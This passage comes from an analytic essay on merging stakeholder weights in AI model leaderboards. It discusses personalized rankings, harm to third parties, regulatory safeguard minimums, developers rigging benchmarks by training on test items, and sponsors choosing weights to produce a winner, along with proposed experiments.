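Other researchers infer preferences from behaviour. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times on the same site (formerly Chatbot Arena). The correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one averaged 0.43 with Elo ratings but only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry, another standard method. The researchers conclude that overall rankings fail most users. Some of the difference between personal and overall rankings is probably noise, though. Twenty models make 190 possible pairs, and these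 people submitted an average of only 59 different prompts, so even people with identical tastes would get different rankings.

Software can also adapt a ranking without asking users for weights. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a language model to produce a separate leaderboard for each prompt. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, found that people's preferences often contradict one another, and then trained models to rank answers by a user's stated preferences. These systems save effort, but they don't show users how much of one criterion is traded for another, so users can't inspect or dispute the trade-off.

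### People who did not choose the weights

A firm can reasonably decide how much speed or cost matters to it, because the firm itself bears the consequences of a slow or expensive model. But if it gives little weight to safeguards against misuse, other people may be harmed. For example, someone could use the firm's product to defraud a stranger who had no say in the weights. On this view, a ranking based only on the firm's priorities can accurately reflect what the firm wants and still be a poor guide to what it should do.

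Munda similarly argues that analysts of public projects have a duty to consider affected people who can't or won't take part in a consultation. His extreme example is a development in the Amazon that threatens an isolated indigenous community. He thinks the analysts must take the community's survival into account even if nobody can invite its members to a focus group.

The risk the firm adds depends on what it does with the model. If P is already on sale, a criminal can use it directly, and the firm's purchase changes little. The firm adds more risk if it builds P into a product that reaches new users or has access to customers' data. A single weight for safeguards doesn't distinguish between these cases.

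The main reply is that regulation, not a scorecard, should set a minimum standard. A law can bind every firm, and voters can hold lawmakers accountable for it. A scorecard publisher that raised the weight on safeguards to protect strangers would impose its own values, and a firm that disliked the result could use another leaderboard. Above a legal minimum, firms could still set their own weights.

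In the example, a minimum safeguards score of 50 would exclude P, and the firm would choose R. A minimum of 60 would leave only Q. The level of the minimum therefore affects the firm's choice more than its weights do, which is a good reason for someone with public authority to set it.

The reply is weaker where no such minimum exists. Until one does, a publisher can show the regulator's ranking next to the firm's and state whom weak safeguards would harm. The firm could still buy P, but it would find it harder to present the decision as purely private.

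### Training for the test

Any ranking that affects sales gives developers a reason to game it. Under a weighted sum, they gain most from training on heavily weighted tests where their model has room to improve. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (May 2026), Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues calculated how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training to reach first place.

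They assumed that training on a test raised the model's score to 100% and left its other scores alone. They then found the smallest sufficient number of tests for each model under four ways of combining scores. The table gives the median across models for the 57 MMLU subjects and for BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 reasoning tasks and 4,507 models.

| Rule | MMLU subjects needed | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed |
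|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority of head-to-head comparisons | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

With an average score, huge gains on a few tests can make up for mediocre results elsewhere. Mean win rate ignores the size of a win, so a model has to overtake its rivals on many more tests. The researchers also proved that, under mean win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is computationally hard in general, although they solved it exactly for these two benchmarks.

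Models already near the top are more worrying than typical ones, because their developers need a smaller boost to reach first place. On MMLU, 14% of models could rank first under the average score by training on five subjects or fewer, compared with 5% under mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the corresponding figures were 0.98% and 0.49%, and majority comparison had the lowest, at 0.33%.

The assumption of perfect scores may overstate the benefit of cheating, since in practice training on leaked questions may help less and can harm other abilities. The study also weighted all tests equally and included no safety measures, so its results don't show how easily someone could rig the agency's ranking, where two criteria carry 80% of the weight.

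HELM's 2025 capabilities leaderboard used average scores instead of mean win rate, partly because adding a model can reorder the others under mean win rate. A publisher more worried about rigging than reordering might choose a different rule. Keeping test questions secret also makes rigging harder under any rule.

### Choosing weights to get a winner

A sponsor who has seen the scores can look for weights that favour a particular model. Rofin and colleagues describe how to do this with standard linear programming, though they intended the method for finding uses that suit a model. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, no model beat all the others head to head when every task counted equally. Google's T5 did when two tasks each got half the weight and the rest got none. Ten of the 22 entries would each have won under some set of weights, so a sponsor could have advertised any of the ten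 as the best for some purpose.

Stakeholders can also manipulate an average by misreporting their weights. Suppose two firms with the usual weights join the regulator. If everyone is honest, the averaged weights favour Q by 5 points. If both firms pretend to care only about capability, the average becomes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which are the firms' true weights, and P wins by 5 points. The regulator could exaggerate in return, and the published weights would then not match anyone's real preferences.

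Stakeholders who vote on rankings may still gain by misstating their preferences. As Gordienko and colleagues note, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more options, broad classes of voting rules can be manipulated unless one voter decides everything. Keeping a separate ranking for each stakeholder gives them much less reason to lie, since exaggerated weights would distort only their own ranking. They might still lie if they expected someone to merge the rankings later.

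Fixing the criteria weights before anyone sees the scores makes manipulation harder, but publishing them early shows developers which tests to target. An assessor could instead deposit the weights with an independent body and publish them with the results, though this works only once unless the weights or the test questions change.

### What would settle the choice

Whether to merge the stakeholders' weights depends first on whether they must act together. Merging discards information for no benefit if the firm and the regulator can act separately. If a ministry must buy one model for everyone, it needs a rule for merging or a person with authority to decide, but it can still publish the separate rankings alongside the result.

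An experiment could show which format readers understand best. Researchers could give real buyers and officials the same scores, randomly assigning each person to see separate stakeholder rankings, an average, or a single ranking merged by vote. They would then ask each person which model to choose, what would be lost by choosing it, and which stakeholders would object. If people who saw only the average could not name the objectors, that would be strong evidence against publishing the average alone. If people who saw separate rankings mostly picked whichever one suited them, a merged ranking with a note of dissent might work better for joint decisions.

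To find out whether people can set their own weights, researchers would need to ask for those weights twice, some weeks apart, and change the range of scores in between. They would also need to follow how the chosen models are used, to see whether people still want the trade-offs they accepted. Jung and colleagues call for larger studies that follow users over time. Such studies should include safety criteria and people who would bear the risks without using the model.
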